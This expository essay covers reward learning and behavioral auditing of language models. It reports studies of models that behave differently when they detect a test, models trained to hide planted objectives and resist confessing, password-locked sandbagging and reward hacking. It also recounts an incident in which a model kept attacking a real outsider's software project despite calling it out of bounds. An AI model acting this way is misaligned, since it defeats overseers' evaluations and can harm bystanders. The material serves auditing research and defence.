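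### Choosing against the whole identified set

When no further evidence is available, developers can still take the ambiguity into account. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to the usual practice of picking one reward that fits and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the decision x whose worst loss over the identified set is smallest:

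x* = argmin over x of max over r in the identified set of Loss(r, x)

Suppose developers must decide how often a model should ask its clarifying question when half the users leave. They consider the three rewards in the earlier table possible and, for simplicity, ignore the KL penalty. Asking is then worth between −3.57 and 3.93, and answering at once is worth −0.22. Compared with the better choice, always asking could lose up to 3.35 and never asking up to 4.15. Asking 55 percent of the time limits the loss to 1.85 under any of the three rewards.

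Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the given use. It measures how much ambiguity can affect the answer, whereas the test by Skalse and colleagues from the first section determines only whether it can. The uninformativeness is zero for tuning on the same prompts and replies, and 1.85 for the clarifying question. The developers can decide whether to accept a loss of 1.85 or look for more evidence. If they want to pass on a single reward, the one with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the identified set, in which case it would not reproduce the observed behavior.

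The method only works if rewards are bounded, and Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Without a bound, the worst case in the clarifying-question example would be infinitely bad, by Theorem 4.2. The method also protects only against rewards in the set, and a wrong assumption about how the original policy arose can exclude the true reward from that set. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it in a single illustrative experiment.

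### Implied rewards compared with separate reward models

Developers also use DPO's implied reward to score new replies. They can compute the log ratio for any reply exactly if they have both the tuned model and the reference model. The scores may still disagree with labelers' preferences because the model generalized badly from its training comparisons, but this is not a failure to identify the implied reward. More comparisons of the right kind can correct such errors, whereas no number of comparisons within prompts can determine a prompt constant.

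Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained DPO models and separate reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On new comparisons from the same source, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52 percent of the experiments, so neither had a clear advantage. On comparisons from other sources, the separate reward model was more accurate more than 90 percent of the time. The accuracy of the DPO models' implied reward was 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower at worst.

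Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the replies separately, first by moving from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and then by keeping the prompts the same but taking the replies from another model. The implied reward did worse in both cases. To see whether this affected training, they used each kind of reward to label new replies for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the model trained with the separate reward model beat GPT-4's replies 13.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for the one trained with the implied reward.

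*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2025) investigates the cause. Its main experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Training comparisons | Test | Separate reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated replies | 66.5% | 60.2% |
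| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implied reward did much worse than a separate reward model when the test replies had similar content to the training replies but used different words. It did better when both were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, so a separate reward model isn't always the safer choice for unfamiliar text. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the implied reward's advantage to future work.

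A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. Models were trained to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four handwritten replies of each kind. The separate reward models and the implied rewards both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models remained perfect, but the implied rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time, reversing the order of nearly every pair.

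This happens because training changes the two scores differently. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply. If that representation captures meaning, an update that raises the score of one reply also raises the scores of replies that mean the same. An implied reward can rise only if the policy gives the reply's particular tokens more probability. Making "Yes" more probable at some point in a text leaves less probability for "Certainly" there, even if the two would mean the same.

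Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token replies, this prevents the implied reward from generalizing at all if training changes only the network's output layer. Training on a comparison of "Yes" with "No" then changes only those two tokens' logits, so the implied rewards of "Certainly" and "Never" stay equal and accuracy on that pair is 50 percent. With longer replies, the effects of different tokens can combine to produce the reversal in the paraphrase experiment.

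They also tested other explanations, including that an implied reward has to learn to write good replies as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implied reward identified the correct route in 99.3 percent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 percent for the separate reward model, although the DPO model never wrote a correct route itself. This is possible because the implied reward depends on how much a reply's probability changed. A correct route that became ten times as likely still almost never appears if its initial probability was one in a trillion. The difference in accuracy persisted when they removed the reference policy from the implied reward, and when they trained separate reward models on the representations of every token instead of only the last.

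More recent results are consistent with this but less controlled. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implied reward of one 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4 percent. Four separate reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0 percent, but their training data differed. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several variants of the DPO loss and found that implied-reward accuracy fell more with two of them, DPO+SFT and DPOP, than with the others.

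A reconstructed reward might therefore score new text better than the exact log ratios do. A separate scoring network fitted to the tuned model's replies could give similar scores to replies that mean the same, even where their log ratios differ. Developers could test this on a model tuned by reinforcement learning by checking whether the reconstructed reward or the log ratios come closer to the original reward model's scores on paraphrases and new prompts.

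## What an auditor can conclude from behavior

An auditor usually wants to make a claim in ordinary words, such as "the model prefers honest answers" or "the model would never help with an attack." Under the test that Skalse and colleagues proposed for harmless ambiguity, behavior supports a claim about the reward if the claim is true for every reward in the identified set. Many claims pass this test only after the auditor narrows them, for example to replies to a single prompt.

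### Which claims every compatible reward supports

The table assumes that tuning reached the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. If it stopped elsewhere, even a claim marked "yes" can be wrong.

| Claim | Do all compatible rewards agree? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives this reply more often than that one here | The claim is about behavior and needs no reward | Samples, or token probabilities if the replies are rare |
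| The reward is higher for this reply than for that one here | Yes | Token probabilities and the reference policy, or many samples from both models |
| The reward weighs honesty above agreeableness | For two particular replies, yes; in general, only under further assumptions | The same, on prompts where the two qualities conflict |
| The reward is higher for one topic than for another | No | Training records |
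| Training rewarded this word | No, except in comparisons of tokens that end the reply | Training records |
| Labelers valued this quality | No | Training records, often including who made each comparison |
| The model would act the same in untested situations | No | Samples or token probabilities from those situations |
| The model represents this goal internally | The claim is about mechanism, so no reward settles it | Evidence from inside the network |

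Saying that a model "prefers this reply to that one here" could mean either of the first two claims, and they can conflict. In the three-reply example, the tuned model gives A more often than C, although C has the higher reward.

Honesty and agreeableness conflict when a user is mistaken or has written a bad poem. Suppose that β = 1 and the log ratio is 2 higher for frankly correcting a wrong medicine dose than for going along with it, but 0.5 higher for flattering the poem than for frankly criticizing it. Every compatible reward has these two gaps, so the auditor can report both. Which quality counts for more overall depends on how many prompts of each kind the auditor chooses to include. A general answer is possible if the reward is a weighted sum of an honesty score and an agreeableness score, with the same weights on every prompt, but other prompts can refute that assumption. Even if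 it holds, comparing the weights requires a common unit for the two scores, because doubling every honesty score halves the honesty weight.

Because of the prompt constants, some compatible rewards score medicine above cooking and others do the reverse. But the difference in score between two replies to the same prompt is the same under all of them. If correct answers score 3 points higher than wrong ones on medical prompts and 1 point higher on cooking prompts, the reward for correctness was three times as large in medicine. The auditor can calculate this ratio without knowing β if the developers used the same β for both topics.

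### What a clean sample rules out

To find out how often a model misbehaves, an auditor needs only samples. If the true rate of bad outputs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If 10,000 samples contain no bad output, the rate of bad outputs is below about 0.03 percent. A service with a million conversations a day could still produce up to 300 bad outputs daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million samples with no bad output.

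The samples have to be independent. Suppose the auditor draws 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, and the model misbehaves whenever the prompt contains a certain trigger. The auditor then learns no more from 100 replies to one prompt than from a single reply. If none of the replies shows misbehavior, the auditor can conclude only that at most about 3 percent of prompts contain the trigger.

The bound also holds only for the mix of prompts in the sample. Suppose 1 percent of the test prompts ask for code, but 20 percent of real requests do. The 10,000 samples then contain 100 requests for code, from which the auditor can conclude only that the model writes bad code in at most about 3 percent of such cases. Bad code could therefore make up 0.6 percent of real outputs, twenty times the figure in the auditor's report. If no test prompt asks for code, the auditor can't use the sample to bound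 the rate of bad code.

An auditor who can see token probabilities can also set a minimum for the rate of bad replies to a given prompt by adding up the exact probabilities of known ones, however rare they are. The maximum still has to come from sampling, since nobody can list every wording of a bad reply.

An auditor needs to sample a model's behavior in a situation, because asking the model what it would do is not a reliable substitute. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The UK AI Security Institute later reran the episode in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes adding to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real outsider or that the model was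 on the real internet. After about four pieces were added, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample.

### Models that can recognize a test

An auditor could avoid the problem of unrepresentative prompts by drawing them at random from real use. This works only if the model treats a test like any other conversation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies models that may respond to a cue that is more common in tests than in real use, such as a standard safety preamble. The main theorem has three assumptions:

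- The evaluator sees behavior only in a finite set of possible test conversations.
- The possible models include some whose replies depend on the cue.
- Two of the possible models behave identically in every test conversation but differently in some others.

By the theorem, no test of this kind can distinguish the two models. The proof uses the probability of one test conversation, which is the product of the evaluator's probabilities of sending each message and the model's probabilities of giving each reply, averaged over the cues that occur in tests. The two models have the same reply probabilities, so every conversation is equally likely with either. Any score computed from the conversations therefore has the same distribution for both, and a verdict based on it does no better than chance.

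The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof would work just as well for two models that ignore cues and happen to agree on the tested prompts, so it repeats the earlier result that an auditor can learn nothing from behavior about states that never occur. The cue matters because random sampling of prompts does not protect against it. An auditor can copy the topics and wording of real requests exactly and still get unrepresentative replies if something else distinguishes the test from real use.

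Santos-Grueiro also bounds how much behavior can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the mutual information between the cue and the setting, assuming both settings are equally likely. I is 0 if the cue is equally common in both settings and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it always reveals the setting. The rate of any kind of output can then differ between the settings by at most √(2I). If the cue let a model guess the setting correctly 57 percent of the time, I would be about 0.01, and the rates could differ by at most 14 percentage points.

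A clean test record tightens this limit. With I = 0.01, a model that never misbehaves in tests can misbehave in at most about 2.9 percent of real conversations, for example by misbehaving only after a rare cue that no test contains. Making tests resemble real use therefore helps, even if the resemblance is imperfect. But nobody knows I for a real model. An auditor could train a classifier to separate test conversations from real ones, but its accuracy would give only a minimum for I, because the model may detect a difference that the classifier missed.

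In the first of two demonstrations that accompany the theorem, simulated agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. The bridge always has guardrails around it in tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always takes the safe path, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Across 100,000 runs in each setting, they failed at almost the same rate in tests, 0.009 and 0.008 percent. In use, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent.

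For the second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples to answer requests with the label REFUSE if the system prompt announced an evaluation and COMPLY if it announced normal use. On new requests, the model gave the right label every time. An evaluator who used only the system prompt announcing an evaluation would have seen a model that always refuses.

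However, the model had learned particular phrases, not how to recognize a test. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the right label in 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases. Santos-Grueiro attributes the drop partly to lost formatting, since two-thirds of the outputs contained neither label, and partly to uncertainty about which of the two policies applied. COMPLY appeared only once, so an auditor who described normal use in other words would have been very unlikely to discover the second policy, which supports the theorem in a different way.

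The demonstration proves that a model can have two policies, but not that ordinary training produces such a model. Santos-Grueiro argues that we can't count on training to favor simpler policies, since standard fine-tuning on a few examples was enough to create this model. But those examples were designed to pair every request with both labels, and preference data normally lack such pairings.

Santos-Grueiro stresses that testing is still useful despite the theorem. Each test a model passes rules out every model that would have failed it. Auditors can also examine records of real conversations, where there is no separate test for the model to recognize. The sampling bound then applies to the period they sampled, and to later use if the users and the model stay the same.

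Some current models respond to cues that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on a task where models often cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 percent, but reduced its predecessor's only from 57 to 53 percent. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the work tentative. Järviniemi and colleagues also observed that newer Anthropic models more often reasoned that they might be being tested, which may partly explain why those models attacked less.

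Adding and removing a suspected cue is therefore a worthwhile check. If behavior changes, the auditor knows that results with the cue don't carry over to conversations without it. If nothing changes, the model may still be responding to a different cue.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

Auditors' skill is hard to measure on ordinary models because nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers have therefore trained models to have a hidden objective or habit and asked auditors to discover it. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward, and further training had taught it to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found it.

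Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same problem to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which analyze a network's internal activity. A single agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to success. In one investigation, an agent found signs in the model's internal activity that it recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this. The success rates may be optimistic because the researchers developed and tested the agents on the same model.

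Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison much broader in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations. They trained four models for each behavior, 56 in all, half on example conversations and half on documents that described the behavior. They then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate unrevealing answers or by a stronger method that also penalized confessions. Before this step, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9 percent of prompts, and those trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 1 and 2 percent.

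An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behavior. Here are its average success rates with some of the tools:

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's reply, having it continue raw text or having it write the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% |
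| Starting the model's reply, with openings from a second model | 51.6% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with help from a second model | 53.2% |
| Having it continue raw text, with texts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Shifting its internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the network's internals, but the auditor needs to control text that a chat service usually adds itself, such as the markers showing whose turn it is. This control gave no advantage when the agent had to think of its own inputs. In two-thirds of the runs where raw text continuation was available, the agent never used it.

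Extra access cannot remove information, so the 22.3 percent must reflect how the agent used the tool. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The success rates therefore measure the agent and the tool together, and a better agent might get more from the same access.

How the target model was trained mattered as much as the tools. For models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confessing, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models given the stronger training, internal tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest targets had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training. For them, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above that of chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues add that all these models may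 be easier to audit than ones whose faults emerged from broad training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves recognizable traces in a network.

An auditor can find a trigger without guessing it, as one of the planted behaviors shows. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behavior when it could only chat with the model. When a tool made the model write user messages, many of them included a claim to work at Anthropic, because users in the training data had made that claim. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The theorem about recognizing tests still applies, because the agent would not have found a trigger this way if it never appeared in such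 messages.

Because one correct guess in ten was enough, these rates don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide their behavior, so the test provides little evidence about models that hide theirs.

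An auditor who can train the model can get evidence that questions alone cannot supply, because two models with the same outputs can respond differently to training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. These models imitated weaker ones so well that the auditors could not detect them from their outputs. The auditors also raised false alarms over harmless oddities in other models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full ability of every underperforming model. Models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals may be harder to restore than models with a password.

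### What internal evidence and training records add

Santos-Grueiro suggests recording a model's internal activity along with its replies. An auditor can then distinguish two models that give identical replies in every test, provided their activity differs in at least some tests. But two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points also differ internally, even if they would behave alike on every input. A difference in activity is therefore useful only if the auditor knows what that activity does.

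An experiment can provide this knowledge. Suppose an auditor finds internal activity that rises when a prompt looks like a test. If suppressing it makes the model misbehave on the same prompts, and suppressing unrelated activity does not, the good behavior depended on the prompt looking like a test. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's ability to predict whether a prompt is a test. However, the experiment covers only the prompts the auditor tried. A mechanism that none of them activates will not appear in the recorded activity, even though it is present in the weights.

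Inspecting a model's internals cannot recover every part of the reward that its behavior leaves undetermined. If labelers had valued every reply to medical prompts 100 units more, their comparisons between replies to the same prompt would not have changed. DPO training on those comparisons would have produced the same weights, so an auditor could not detect the difference by analyzing the network.

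Training records are more useful for claims about the reward. They can supply the reference policy and β, which the inversion needs. If they include the reward model, the auditor can look up the training reward, including its prompt constants, and see which tokens received it. Comparing this reward with the log ratios shows how far from the optimum tuning stopped. However, the reward model's constants are a by-product of how the developers fitted the model, so they are not evidence about the labelers.

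The records also don't show which goal the model learned. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a flawed reward can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. At the optimum, tuning then leaves the odds between the two replies the same as in the reference policy. A model that aims for valid proofs and one that aims for convincing ones could get identical scores throughout training, and their records would be the same. An auditor who suspects that a model aims for convincing arguments can write problems on which a convincing argument differs from a valid one, and see which the model produces. The sampling bound also applies to this test, because its results are a sample.
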